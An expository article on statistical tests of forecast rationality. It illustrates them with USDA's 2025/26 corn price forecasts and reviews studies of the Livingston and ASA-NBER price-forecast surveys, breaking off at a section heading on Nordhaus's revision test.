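# Tests of Forecast Rationality: How Successive Forecasts of the Same Quantity Should Change

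## What a rational sequence of forecasts looks like

Tests of forecast rationality check statistically whether a forecaster made full use of the available information. Economists developed them mainly for inflation, output and prices, which central banks, government agencies and panels of private forecasters predict repeatedly as the date approaches. A rational forecast is the one with the lowest expected loss given what the forecaster could know at the time, where "loss" measures how bad an error of a given size is. A rational forecast can still be badly wrong, because much of what moves a price happens after the forecast is made, but its errors should not be ones that someone could have foreseen.

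The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz set out the standard regression test in 1969. In the 1980s William Nordhaus pointed out that repeated forecasts of the same quantity allow a sharper test, because the change from each forecast to the next should be unpredictable. Both tests use a little probability theory, which is easier to follow with a real set of forecasts.

### One season's corn price

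Every month the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) forecasts the average price that American farmers will receive for a season's corn. The season, or marketing year, runs from 1 September to 31 August, and the forecasts for it begin in the preceding May. A federal programme called Price Loss Coverage (PLC) pays farmers when the season's average falls below a reference price, which is $4.42 a bushel for the 2025 crop. In December 2025 the forecast was $4.00, so Stiles (2025) listed a projected payment of 42 cents a bushel in *USDA December Outlook for 2025 PLC Payment*.

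USDA's forecast of the average corn price for the 2025/26 season started at $4.20 in May 2025 (USDA Economic Research Service, 2025) and was still $4.20 in July (USDA Farm Service Agency, *2019/20-2025/26 Market Year Average (MYA) Prices*, 2025). In August USDA cut it by 30 cents. According to The Cattle Range's *U.S. 2025/26 corn supplies sharply higher on area, yield gains* (2025), USDA had just raised its estimate of the harvested area by nearly 2 million acres and its estimate of the yield by 7.8 bushels an acre, and it now expected much more corn to be left over at the end of the season. USDA raised the forecast by 10 cents in November, in its *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2025), the first of these monthly reports since September. The forecast was $4.10 in January (USDA Farm Service Agency, 2026) and rose by another 5 cents in April (Farm Policy News, *USDA Raises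 Wheat, Corn and Soy Price Estimates*, 2026). It was still $4.15 in July 2026, in a USDA table that AgManager.info (2026) reproduced, with the final price due on 30 September.

| USDA report | Forecast for 2025/26 ($ a bushel) | Revision (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 4.20 | |
| June and July 2025 | 4.20 | 0 |
| August 2025 | 3.90 | −30 |
| September 2025 | 3.90 | 0 |
| November 2025 | 4.00 | +10 |
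| December 2025 | 4.00 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 4.10 | +10 |
| February and March 2026 | 4.10 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 4.15 | +5 |
| May to July 2026 | 4.15 | 0 |

The outcome is the realised value of what USDA is forecasting, here the season's average price. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. A forecast revision is the newer forecast minus the older one, and the horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date of the outcome. USDA's successive forecasts are of the same outcome at ever shorter horizons, and economists call such a sequence fixed-event forecasts.

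Fixed-horizon forecasts, also called rolling-event forecasts, always look the same distance ahead, so each new forecast is for a later date. The polling firm Gallup, for instance, used to collect forecasts every month of British inflation twelve months ahead. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates, 2003) contrasts that survey with one by the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which asked about 70 fund managers every month for about two years to forecast inflation in the same December. The difference between successive Merrill Lynch answers is therefore a revision, whereas Gallup's January and February answers can't be compared in this way because they concern different months.

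Many agencies publish two sequences of forecasts side by side, so it is easy to mistake a difference between them for a revision. In May 2026 USDA published its first price forecast for the 2026/27 corn crop, $4.40, "up 25 cents". The 25 cents was the difference between two seasons, not a revision. *Fixed-Horizon Commodity Price Forecasts from WASDE Reports* (Mackereth and Bora, 2026) uses this overlap, blending the current season's forecast with the next season's to get a price forecast that is always for twelve months ahead.

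### Why the best forecast is the conditional mean

Suppose that a forecaster's loss is the squared error, so that missing by 20 cents costs four times as much as missing by 10. Write Y for the outcome, I for the information the forecaster has, f for the forecast, and m for the mean of Y given I, which is the conditional mean. The error splits into two pieces, Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f). Squaring it, and averaging over everything that might still happen, gives

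E[(Y − f)² | I] = E[(Y − m)² | I] + (m − f)².

The cross term drops out because m − f is a fixed number once I is given and Y − m averages zero. The first term on the right is the uncertainty left in the outcome, which the forecaster cannot reduce. The second term is never negative and is zero when f equals m, so the rational forecast under squared-error loss is the conditional mean.

Suppose a price will end at 380 cents with probability three quarters and at 460 cents otherwise, so its mean is 400. A forecast of 400 has an expected squared error of 1,200. A forecast of 380, the likelier price, has 1,600, and the extra 400 is the square of the 20 cents between 380 and the mean. The mean is the best forecast under squared error, even though the price cannot end there. If the penalty for a miss grew only in proportion to its size, 380 would be the better forecast, with an average miss of 20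 cents against 30 for a forecast of 400.

### Revisions that nobody can predict

Forecasters keep what they know and add to it. When that is so, the law of iterated expectations applies: today's mean of tomorrow's conditional mean is today's conditional mean. In symbols, if I₁ is the earlier information and I₂ contains all of I₁ plus some news, then

E[ E[Y | I₂] | I₁ ] = E[Y | I₁].

Each piece of news that might arrive would lead to its own new forecast. The average of these new forecasts, weighted by the probability of the news behind each, equals the current forecast, which already averages over all the possibilities. The expected revision is therefore zero.

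In the earlier example, suppose that a crop report due next month will settle whether the price is 380 or 460 cents. The forecast of 400 will then fall by 20 cents with probability three quarters or rise by 60 cents with probability one quarter, so the mean revision is −15 + 15 = 0. Rationality requires the mean revision to be zero, so the forecast is rational even though a fall is three times as likely as a rise.

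A forecaster already knows the earlier revisions, so the next revision must average zero whatever they were, and is therefore uncorrelated with all of them. This lack of correlation is the main sign of what economists call sequential rationality, in which every forecast in a sequence is rational when it is made. If a forecaster's upward revisions tend to come in runs, some of the later rise was foreseeable at the time of the earlier one and should have been included in the forecast then. Bakhshi and colleagues describe rational forecasts as approaching the outcome along a spiky path, and regard a smooth path as suspicious.

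The size of a revision can be quite predictable even when its direction is not. Mackereth and Bora model the monthly price as last month's price plus a new shock whose variance depends on the stage of the crop's production cycle. A grain trader may well know that August will bring a big revision, as it did in 2025, without knowing whether it will be up or down.

After August 2025, every change to the corn forecast was upward, by 10, 10 and 5 cents. One season is too little to show whether the forecaster had cut too far and then reversed the cut in stages; the tests need many seasons. If rises and falls are equally likely, three changes in a row will have the same sign one time in four. The published figures also changed only in multiples of 5 cents, so they did not show small changes in the forecaster's view.

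### The error is the sum of the revisions still to come

Any forecast error can be taken apart. Call the successive forecasts f₁, f₂ and f₃, with the outcome Y after them. Then

Y − f₁ = (f₂ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂) + (Y − f₃).

The error of a forecast, measured as the outcome minus the forecast, is the sum of the revisions that follow it, because the intermediate forecasts cancel. The last revision is the outcome minus the final forecast. For example, USDA's November 2025 report put the corn price for the 2024/25 season, which had ended in August, at $4.24. September's forecast had been $4.30, so the last revision was −6 cents. For the 2025/26 season, the error of the August forecast of $3.90 is the sum of revisions of 10, 10 and 5 cents, plus the final average price minus $4.15.

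A forecast's error is the sum of all later revisions, counting the change from the final forecast to the outcome as the last revision. This holds for any forecaster, good or bad. Bakhshi and colleagues work backwards from the outcome to show that a rational forecaster's revisions are also unpredictable. The error of the final forecast is the last revision, so if nobody can predict that error, nobody can predict the last revision. The error of the forecast before it is the sum of the last two revisions. Given past information, both this sum and the last revision have mean zero, so the second-to-last revision must too. Repeating this step shows that every revision back to the first is unpredictable. Tests on errors and tests on revisions therefore test the same hypothesis, though they can perform quite differently in small samples.

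Rational revisions are uncorrelated with one another, so the variance of a forecast error is the sum of the variances of all later revisions. Each month that passes removes one term from the sum, which is why rational forecasts get better, or at least no worse, as the horizon shrinks.

### Three shocks and two forecasters

In an invented market, a price has an expected value of 400 cents. Over three months it receives three independent shocks, s₁, s₂ and s₃, each equally likely to be plus or minus 10 cents, so each has a variance of 100. The outcome is 400 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃. A rational forecaster starts at 400 and adds each shock in full as it arrives.

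A second, cautious forecaster sees the same shocks but each month moves only halfway from their previous forecast to the rational one. If all three shocks are +10, the rational forecasts are 400, 410, 420 and 430, and the cautious ones are 400, 405, 412.5 and 421.25.

| Month | Rational forecast | Variance | Mean squared error | Half-speed forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
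| 0 | 400 | 0 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| 1 | 400 + s₁ | 100 | 200 | 400 + s₁/2 | 225 |
| 2 | 400 + s₁ + s₂ | 200 | 100 | 400 + 3s₁/4 + s₂/2 | 131.25 |
| 3 | 400 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ | 300 | 0 | 400 + 7s₁/8 + 3s₂/4 + s₃/2 | 32.8 |

In the rational columns, the forecast variance and the mean squared error always add to 300, the variance of the outcome. As the forecasts incorporate more information about the outcome, their variance rises and the mean squared error falls by the same amount. Patton and Timmermann (2011) build a family of tests in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds* on regularities like this one, which come up again with the Federal Reserve's forecasts.

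The half-speed forecaster's three revisions are

- month 1: s₁/2
- month 2: s₁/4 + s₂/2
- month 3: s₁/8 + s₂/4 + s₃/2.

Each revision equals half of the previous revision plus half of the new shock, so the first shock is still changing the forecast in month 3. This is smoothing, which means spreading a change over several revisions even though all the information for it is already available. Nordhaus's regression of revisions on past revisions is designed to detect it. The forecaster's errors average zero and shrink every month, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would see steady improvement.

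### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression and two grades of efficiency

Mincer and Zarnowitz's test needs only outcomes and forecasts. The researcher collects many outcomes, takes the forecast of each one at the same horizon, and fits the line

outcome = α + β × forecast + residual.

Rationality implies an intercept α of zero and a slope β of one. The error of a rational forecast cannot be correlated with the forecast, because otherwise the forecaster could use the forecast to predict the error and correct it. The slope of a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the right-hand variable. Since the outcome is the forecast plus an uncorrelated error, its covariance with the forecast equals the variance of the forecast, and the slope is one.

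In month 1 the half-speed forecaster has a slope of 2 and an intercept of −400, so a reader who sees the forecast go from 400 to 405 should double the move and expect 410. The slope falls to about 1.54 in month 2 and about 1.35 in month 3. A slope above one means the forecasts move too little. A forecaster who overreacts, moving the forecast 20 cents for every 10-cent shock, would have a slope of one half in month 1. One who is always 10 cents too high but otherwise rational has a slope of one and an intercept of −10.

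A forecaster can pass this regression while ignoring useful information. A third forecaster, for example, reads everything except the export figures. If s₂ is news about exports, this forecaster's forecasts are 400, 400 + s₁, 400 + s₁, and 400 + s₁ + s₃. The month-3 error is s₂, which is unrelated to the forecast and to every earlier revision, so the regression gives an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Yet the mean squared error in month 3 is 100, while the rational forecaster's is zero.

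Economists call forecasts weakly efficient if nobody can predict their errors and revisions from past forecasts and revisions, and strongly efficient if nobody can predict their errors from anything known when the forecasts were made. The third forecaster is weakly but not strongly efficient, which a researcher can discover only by adding export figures to the regression.

Weak efficiency still gets most of the attention because, as Bakhshi and colleagues explain, a forecaster's own past revisions are the easiest information to get, and no forecaster can claim not to know them. They also cite a 1983 result by Andrew Abel and Frederic Mishkin that leaving other variables out of the regression does not invalidate the test. A failure therefore still counts against the forecasts, though a pass covers only the variables that the researcher included.

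### Overlapping errors

Rational forecasts with a fixed horizon can have correlated errors, which has misled many people. If someone rationally forecasts a price three months ahead, every month, the error of the January forecast comes from the shocks of February, March and April, and the error of the February forecast comes from those of March, April and May. The two errors share two of their three shocks, so if the shocks have equal variance, their correlation is two thirds. The errors of forecasts made two months apart share one shock and have a correlation of one third, and those of forecasts made three or more months apart are uncorrelated. The correlation doesn't mean the forecaster was slow to respond to past errors, because the January error was still unknown in February.

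When a forecaster makes a twelve-month forecast every month, neighbouring errors have a correlation of eleven twelfths. A researcher might collect ten years of these forecasts, 120 in all, and test whether the average error differs from zero. The textbook standard error treats the 120 errors as independent, but they contain only about as much information as ten independent errors. The correct standard error is about 3.4 times as large. A researcher who uses the textbook one and tests at the 5 per cent level will reject rationality more than half the time, even when the forecaster is perfectly rational.

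The usual remedy is a standard error that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West devised in 1987, which accounts for the correlation between nearby errors. It only partly solves the problem, because the researcher has to estimate those correlations from the same short sample. Testing revisions is better where the data permit. Each rational revision reflects only that month's news, so successive revisions do not overlap, which is a good part of why fixed-event forecasts are so useful.

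A late shock affects the errors of all earlier forecasts of the same outcome. If the oil price jumps in the last month, every earlier forecast of that year's inflation turns out too low, and two years of errors in the same direction reflect a single surprise. The Merrill Lynch data cover seven December inflation rates, typically with 23 forecasts each, and the forecasts were mostly too high in six of the seven cases. Bakhshi and colleagues could reject a zero average error for each year separately, but they warn that, because of these shared shocks, a single year's result is no evidence against rationality. Over the whole data set, they conclude that the fund managers' inflation forecasts were too high. The evidence of inefficiency was much weaker. They found nothing significant in their tests on revisions once they allowed for the correlation that rationality itself produces, which is unsurprising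 with only seven outcomes.

### Consistency without rationality

Researchers can also test revisions between published forecasts without knowing the outcome. For some quantities this is the only option. Nobody observes the volatility of a share price directly, and first estimates of a country's output are noisy. Patton and Timmermann show that researchers can use the latest forecast in place of the outcome to test the earlier ones.

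They acknowledge that these tests examine only consistency, the agreement among forecasts at different horizons, and that consistent forecasts can be unrelated to the quantity being forecast. They illustrate this with forecasts constructed in the theoretically optimal way for an artificial series that is independent of the real one.

In the corn-like market, suppose a fourth forecaster ignores the price and tosses a coin each month, adding 10 cents for heads and subtracting 10 for tails. The forecasts start at 400 and have variances of 0, 100, 200 and 300, exactly like the rational ones, and their revisions average zero and are uncorrelated. No test that uses only the forecasts can distinguish this forecaster from the rational one, because these are rational forecasts of a different quantity, 400 plus the sum of the coin-toss adjustments. Comparing them with the actual price reveals the problem.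 The mean squared errors are 300, 400, 500 and 600, rising as the date approaches, and the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is zero. In the sum of revisions, the coin-tosser's faults all appear in the last revision, the outcome minus the final forecast, which a pure consistency test leaves out.

### What the researcher has to assume

Before running any of these tests, a researcher has to settle what the forecaster knew, which version of the outcome to use, and what loss the forecaster was trying to minimize. A mistake about any of these can lead a test to reject rationality.

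Whether a forecaster could have known something often depends on a few days' difference. St. Joseph Post's *Not much change to corn and soybeans in the June WASDE* (2025) reported on 13 June 2025 that USDA had kept its corn price forecast at $4.20 and would release its survey of planted acreage on 30 June. Suppose a researcher files both under "June 2025" and finds that the acreage survey helps to predict the error of the June forecast. The forecaster has done nothing wrong, because the survey was not yet available. Researchers can make this dating mistake even more easily with quarterly data.

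Vintage, meaning which published version of a figure one uses, matters because statistical agencies revise their figures. In November 2025, USDA raised its figure for the 2024 corn harvest by 25 million bushels, a year after the harvest. Revisions to output and other national accounts can be large, and Patton and Timmermann raise the question of whether forecasters were trying to predict the first release or the final revision. If a change in definition moves the final figure, forecasts that were rational for the first release can look biased when compared with the final one. This problem affects season-average farm prices much less than output, which is one advantage of testing rationality on prices.

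Everything above, including the use of the conditional mean as the best forecast, assumes squared-error loss. The forecaster who said 380 for a price with a mean of 400 would have an average error of +20 cents over many such cases. A Mincer-Zarnowitz regression would indicate bias, even though 380 was the best possible forecast for someone whose loss rises in proportion to the size of the error. Asymmetric loss, where forecasting too high is worse than forecasting too low or the reverse, has the same effect and is a possible explanation in the case of the US government's energy price forecasts. A rejection alone therefore cannot show whether a forecaster wasted information or was minimising a different loss.

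## Price forecasts in the Livingston and ASA-NBER surveys

Economists ran the first rationality tests on private price forecasts with data collected by Joseph Livingston, a Philadelphia newspaper columnist who wrote about finance. In 1947 he began writing twice a year to a few dozen economists, most of them in business and finance, to ask for their forecasts of the economy, including the level of the consumer price index (CPI) six and twelve months after the survey. He printed the averages in June and December. The number of people who forecast the CPI rose from 28 in June 1947 to about 60 by the early 1960s.

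The survey became important in the 1970s, when some macroeconomists were arguing that people who use all available information will anticipate the government's policies and adjust to them in advance, so the policies may do little for output or jobs. Nobody can observe the expectations of a whole economy, but Livingston had been asking well-informed people for theirs for a quarter of a century.

### Pesando's two conditions

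Pesando (1975), in *A Note on the Rationality of the Livingston Price Expectations*, started from a model of inflation itself. Write πₜ for the inflation rate over half-year t. Pesando assumed that it depends on inflation in the five half-years before it:

πₜ = β₁πₜ₋₁ + β₂πₜ₋₂ + … + β₅πₜ₋₅ + uₜ,

where uₜ is news. A forecaster who makes proper use of past inflation should forecast the next half-year with the same weights β. Pesando called this efficiency. It covers one part of strong efficiency, since past inflation is only one of the things that a forecaster knows.

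Livingston's respondents also forecast twelve months ahead, which implies a forecast for the half-year after next. The formula for that half-year includes the next half-year's inflation, which is not yet known, so forecasters have to substitute their own forecast of it. Pesando called this consistency. Suppose that only the previous two half-years matter, with weights of 0.5 on the later and 0.3 on the earlier, and that inflation was 4 per cent in the later and 2 per cent in the earlier. The forecast for the next half-year is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 per cent. For the half-year after that it is 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.5 per cent. Someone who answers 2.6 and then 3.5 has made an efficient short forecast, but the longer one is inconsistent with it.

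Pesando regressed actual inflation, the shorter forecasts and the longer forecasts on the same past inflation rates, using Livingston's published averages for 1959–69. An F-test then measures how much worse the regressions fit when they must share one set of weights. A large F-ratio means that the weights differ by more than chance would explain. The shorter forecasts passed the efficiency test, with an F-ratio of 1.31, below the 2.49 needed for rejection at the 5 per cent level. The forecasts clearly failed the consistency test, with an F-ratio of 20.75.

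### What the respondents knew

Livingston often adjusted the average forecasts before publishing them. Carlson (1977) found this in *A Study of Price Forecasts* by working from the original answers, which Livingston had kept. Late in 1957, for example, the latest CPI on the questionnaire was 121.1, and respondents on average forecast 121.2 for the following June. The November index then came out at 121.6. Next to that number, the average would have looked like a forecast of falling prices, so Livingston added 0.5 and published 121.7.

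Carlson also checked how many months the "six-month" forecasts covered. Earlier researchers had measured the forecast change to June from the December index, which no respondent could have seen in early December. Carlson wrote to 50 regular participants and 32 replied, though some would not give exact dates. Of those who did, 22 knew the October index when they answered and eight knew only the September one. Twenty-five were forecasting the June index and four the May index. The typical "six-month" forecast therefore covered eight months, from October to June, and the "twelve-month" forecast covered fourteen.

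The implied inflation rate depends on the base month. In December 1973 the latest known index was October's 136.6, and the average forecast for June was 141.4, a rise of 3.5 per cent. Over eight months that is an annual rate of 5.3 per cent, but over six it would be 7.2 per cent. Measuring from the actual December index also distorts the results when inflation is picking up, because that index is higher than the respondents expected. Their inflation forecast then looks lower than it was, and their error larger.

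Carlson repeated Pesando's tests on the corrected averages and on the same respondents' forecasts of wholesale prices. The table shows the F-ratios.

| Forecasts for 1959–69 | Efficiency | Consistency | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesando: published CPI averages | 1.31 | 20.75 | 3.48 |
| Carlson: corrected CPI averages | 8.00 | 4.82 | 5.87 |
| Carlson: corrected wholesale price averages | 0.26 | 1.55 | 0.48 |
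| Needed to reject at the 5 per cent level | 2.49 | 2.49 | 2.02 |

The CPI forecasts now failed the efficiency test as well. Livingston's adjustments had probably hidden the failure by adding information the respondents did not have. The wholesale price forecasts passed every test, and Carlson thought it hardly likely that the same people were rational about one index and irrational about the other. One possible reason is that wholesale prices are more volatile, and 22 surveys may be too few to estimate five weights precisely from a noisy series. The split did not depend on Pesando's method, since Smith (1984), in *Tests of Efficiency and Unbiasedness of the Livingston Price Expectations*, corrected for overlapping forecast spans and unequal error variances and also rejected rationality for consumer prices but not for producer prices, the later name for the wholesale index.

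Carlson also objected that Pesando's test used hindsight, because it estimated the five weights from the whole of 1959–69, and nobody forecasting in 1960 could have known them. Carlson instead re-estimated the weights every six months from only the previous six years, and used them to forecast. Two price indexes, two periods and two horizons gave eight comparisons. The Livingston averages were closer to the outcome more often than the formula's forecasts in all eight, and had the smaller mean squared error in seven. The formula was a weak benchmark, since six years gives only 12 observations for estimating five weights, but the respondents could at least have used it.

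The respondents still underestimated inflation most of the time. Between 1947 and 1975, the average CPI forecast eight months ahead was too high in only 10 of 58 surveys. Carlson attributed this to unpredictable events, including the Korean War and the price surge of 1973–74, and to people learning only gradually how strong demand was. Such a lopsided split would be extremely unlikely if the 58 errors were independent, but they aren't, because one inflationary episode can cause errors in several surveys in a row. How much of the bias this explains depends on how many separate surprises one counts.

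### Unequal variances

The F-test that Pesando and Carlson used assumes that the regressions it compares have equal residual variances. Mullineaux (1978), in *On Testing for Rationality*, checked this assumption with Bartlett's test and rejected it at the 5 per cent level.

A little algebra shows that the assumption was never plausible. Suppose the forecasts are efficient. Each one is then the weighted sum of past inflation plus v, where v stands for whatever else the forecaster had in mind. The outcome is the forecast plus an error e, so

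inflation = weighted sum of past inflation + v + e.

Regressing forecasts on past inflation leaves a residual v, and regressing inflation itself on past inflation leaves v + e, where e is the forecast error. If forecasts are rational, e is uncorrelated with v, so the inflation residuals must have the larger variance unless the forecasts are perfect. Rational but imperfect forecasts would therefore violate the test's assumption that the two variances are equal.

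Mullineaux got round this by subtracting the forecast regression from the inflation regression, which leaves a single regression of the forecast error on past inflation:

forecast error = b₀ + b₁πₜ₋₁ + … + b₅πₜ₋₅ + residual.

Efficiency requires every b to be zero, and with only one regression there are no variances to compare. For Carlson's corrected CPI averages for 1959–69, the F-ratio was 1.48, well below the 2.85 needed to reject efficiency. Mullineaux rejected efficiency for the published averages. Pesando had not rejected it for the published averages and Carlson had rejected it for the corrected ones, so the new test reversed both results.

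The corrected averages passed, but not very convincingly. Mullineaux's five coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.57. On those estimates, if inflation ran a percentage point higher for two and a half years, the forecasts would fall more than half a point further below the outcome. Twenty-two surveys were too few to distinguish this effect from zero.

Mullineaux had also measured the errors from April to October, although the respondents were forecasting December, by assuming that they expected a constant inflation rate. Hafer and Resler (1980), in *The "Rationality" of Survey-Based Inflation Forecasts*, ran the same regression with three different spans. For 1959–69 the F-ratio was 1.54 for April to October, 2.36 for May to December and 3.52 for April to December. They rejected efficiency only for April to December, the span that Carlson's poll supports. When they extended the sample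 to 1978, they rejected it for all three. They also rejected unbiasedness at the 1 per cent level for every span and sample, mainly because the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope was above one.

Hafer and Resler could not reject efficiency for the fourteen-month forecasts, however. Because successive forecasts overlap, they tested the June and December surveys separately. This left only 11 observations in each regression for 1959–69, and they warned against reading much into the result.

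### From averages to individual answers

All these tests used the respondents' average forecast. In 1981 Stephen Figlewski and Paul Wachtel pooled 1,864 individual Livingston forecasts from 1947–75 in one Mincer-Zarnowitz regression and rejected unbiasedness. Pesando could not reject it using the averages for 1959–69.

A test of the average forecast can reject rationality when every forecaster is rational, and it can miss bias in individual forecasts. In the invented market described earlier, a price starts at 400 cents and receives three independent shocks of plus or minus 10. Suppose one forecaster learns only the first shock, s₁, and another only the second, s₂. They forecast 400 + s₁ and 400 + s₂. Each forecast is rational given what the forecaster knows, and each has a Mincer-Zarnowitz slope of 1. Their average is 400 + (s₁ + s₂)/2, which moves by only half of their combined news, so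 its slope is 2 and a test of the average will reject rationality. Economists later based a test on this difference between individual and average forecasts, by regressing errors on revisions. Bias can be missed because individual errors cancel. If one forecaster is always 10 cents too high and another always 10 cents too low, the average looks unbiased.

Zarnowitz (1992), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a chapter first published as an article in 1985, pointed out a different problem with putting all the individual answers into one regression. In any one survey, all the forecasters face the same outcome, so a regression of that outcome on fifty different forecasts gives a slope of zero, however good the forecasters are. Pooling many surveys weakens the effect because the outcomes then vary as well, but adding more forecasters to the same surveys does not. Figlewski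 and Wachtel's 1,864 forecasts covered fewer than 60 survey dates.

### Keane and Runkle on the GNP deflator

Better data on individuals came from a survey that the American Statistical Association (ASA) and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) started at the end of 1968. Every quarter, professional forecasters in business, finance, universities and government predicted several variables for the current quarter and the next four, including the GNP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. The organisers identified each forecaster only by a code, which lets researchers follow individuals over time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over the survey in 1990, according to Zarnowitz and Braun's *Twenty-Two Years of the NBER-ASA Quarterly Economic Outlook Surveys* (1992). The survey is now called the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

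Zarnowitz tested 79 of these forecasters, each of whom had answered at least 12 surveys between 1968 and early 1979, and ran a separate regression for each person, variable and horizon. At the 5 per cent level, 51 per cent of the deflator series failed the test for unbiasedness, compared with 11 per cent of the series for real GNP and 6 per cent of those for unemployment. Nearly everyone had forecast too little inflation. The average error in forecasts of the quarterly inflation rate grew from 0.16 percentage points for the current quarter to 0.61 for four quarters ahead.

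Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, used individual deflator forecasts from the same survey and did not reject rationality. They gave four reasons why their result differed from most earlier ones.

Keane and Runkle tested individual forecasts instead of averages. This can explain why their results differed from those of Pesando and Carlson, but not why they disagreed with Zarnowitz, who had also tested individual forecasts.

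They also compared the forecasts with the government's first published figures. Zarnowitz had instead used the last figures available before the benchmark revisions of 1976 and 1980, and acknowledged that this required forecasters to predict revisions to the first figures as well. If revisions mostly go one way for several years, a whole panel of good forecasters will look biased.

Keane and Runkle's next reason, the weakest of the four, was that professional forecasters have an economic incentive to state their expectations accurately. Most of Livingston's respondents were also business economists, and he printed a list of their names under his column, while the ASA-NBER forecasters were anonymous. Zarnowitz and Braun wonder whether anonymity made these forecasters feel less responsible for their answers.

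The last reason was statistical, and it has had the most influence on later work. An oil price rise that surprises one forecaster surprises nearly all of them, so their errors for the same quarter are correlated. Suppose 40 people forecast the same quarter, each with an error variance of σ², and the correlation between any two errors is one half. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + 39 × ½) / 40 ≈ 0.51σ².

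A researcher who treats the 40 errors as independent will calculate a variance of σ²/40, or 0.025σ², and a standard error about 4.5 times too small. Forty such forecasters provide about as much information as two independent ones. Keane and Runkle devised an estimator that allows for this correlation and so gives accurate standard errors, which are usually much larger.

Larger standard errors also make real bias harder to detect, so Keane and Runkle's result is weaker evidence for rationality than it may seem. The period probably mattered too, because their 1968 to 1986 sample includes both the rise in inflation that surprised forecasters in the 1970s and the fall in the early 1980s. Errors from the two episodes would tend to cancel out.

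### Forecasters who differ

A test that pools individual forecasters assumes that they all share the same intercept and slope. Bonham and Cohen (2001), in *To Aggregate, Pool, or Neither*, examined this condition, which they call microhomogeneity. They considered outcomes that are integrated, meaning that they wander without returning to a fixed level, as many prices do. The forecasts they considered are cointegrated with the outcomes, meaning that the two never drift far apart. In that case, if microhomogeneity holds, regressions on the average forecast and on the pooled forecasts both give correct estimates in large samples.

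If the market of the two half-informed forecasters also has a starting level that both know, and that level varies from season to season with variance V, the slope for their average forecast is (V + 100)/(V + 50). The slope is 2 when V is zero, but about 1.005 when V is 10,000. A wandering level brings the slope close to 1 because private news then accounts for only a tiny part of the movement in the forecasts.

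Bonham and Cohen rejected microhomogeneity for a number of variables in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and concluded that, for those variables, researchers can only test unbiasedness one forecaster at a time. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because individual records are short. Zarnowitz's forecasters had answered 23 surveys on average. Among deflator series from people with 20 or more surveys, 76 per cent failed the test for unbiasedness, against 17 per cent of those from people with 12 to 19, although the two groups had covered much the same years. Someone with a dozen forecasts may therefore pass only because the test has too few observations to detect bias.

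Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, found a way to keep forecasters separate while still learning from all of them at once. Their data came from the Blue Chip survey, in which business economists forecast the same calendar year month after month. Each forecast therefore has three labels: the forecaster i, the target year t, and the horizon h, in months. They split the forecast error into three parts:

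error = φᵢ + λₜₕ + εᵢₜₕ.

Here φᵢ is the forecaster's bias, λₜₕ is the sum of the shocks that hit everyone between the forecast and the end of the year, and εᵢₜₕ is the forecaster's own noise. Averaging one person's errors over many years and horizons gives an estimate of φ, because the shocks tend to cancel. Subtracting each person's bias from their errors and averaging across people gives λ. The difference between λ at twelve months and at eleven is the common news of the month in between, so the panel also gives a monthly record of surprises.

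If the forecasters are rational, every φ is zero. The framework also determines which errors should be correlated. If two forecasts of the same year are made twelve and nine months before it ends, their errors share nine months of shocks, no matter who made them. A single calculation therefore accounts for both the correlation across forecasters that Keane and Runkle allowed for and the overlap between horizons. The researcher has to assume, however, that a common shock adds the same amount to everyone's error.

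### Testing against many variables at once

Pesando tested the forecasts against five past inflation rates. Strong efficiency covers much more information, and researchers can now collect hundreds of series for any date. Carlson's complaint about hindsight applies here too, since with enough variables some will predict past errors by luck. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2020), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, gave a machine-learning algorithm only the data that respondents could have had at each date and compared its forecasts with theirs. They found large systematic errors even among professional forecasters, who gave too much weight to their own forecasts relative to other information. Some hindsight remains, because forecasters in the 1980s did not have the algorithm.

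Lee and Wang (2025), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, deal with the number of variables, and they don't assume squared-error loss. They start from a loss function that Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann proposed in 2005:

L = [α + (1 − 2α) × 1(e < 0)] × |e|ᵖ.

The term 1(e < 0) equals one when the forecast was too high and zero otherwise. Forecasts that were too low therefore get a weight of α, and forecasts that were too high a weight of 1 − α. Squared error is the case with α = ½ and p = 2. If a forecaster minimises this loss, then for any variable V that they knew at the time,

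E[ V × (1(e < 0) − α) × |e|ᵖ⁻¹ ] = 0.

Economists call this a moment condition. When p is 1 and V is a constant, α is the share of forecasts that were too high. Livingston's respondents were too high in 10 of 58 surveys, so α is 0.17, as if they considered forecasting too much inflation nearly five times as bad as forecasting too little. It is hard to see why they would. But some α always satisfies a single condition, so bias alone is never grounds for rejecting rationality in this framework. With several variables, one α must satisfy all the conditions together, and the J statistic measures how far it is from doing so.

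The answer depends on which variables the researcher chooses, and six candidates allow 63 different sets. Irrelevant variables distort the estimate of α in small samples, and variables that violate the condition distort it in samples of any size. Lee and Wang add a penalty to the estimation that automatically keeps the conditions that are both valid and informative. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters they found α close to ½ for the price index and for real output, which supports using squared error in tests on the deflator. For consumption and investment α was well away from ½, and forecasts that were too high carried the larger loss.

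Dropping the conditions that fail can hide inefficiency. A condition may fail because the forecaster never had the variable, in which case it should be dropped. It will also fail if the forecaster had the variable and ignored it, which is what a test of strong efficiency is supposed to detect. If researchers drop both kinds, the J-test covers only the information that forecasters used well. Researchers can distinguish the two only by checking publication dates.

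## Nordhaus's test of forecast revisions

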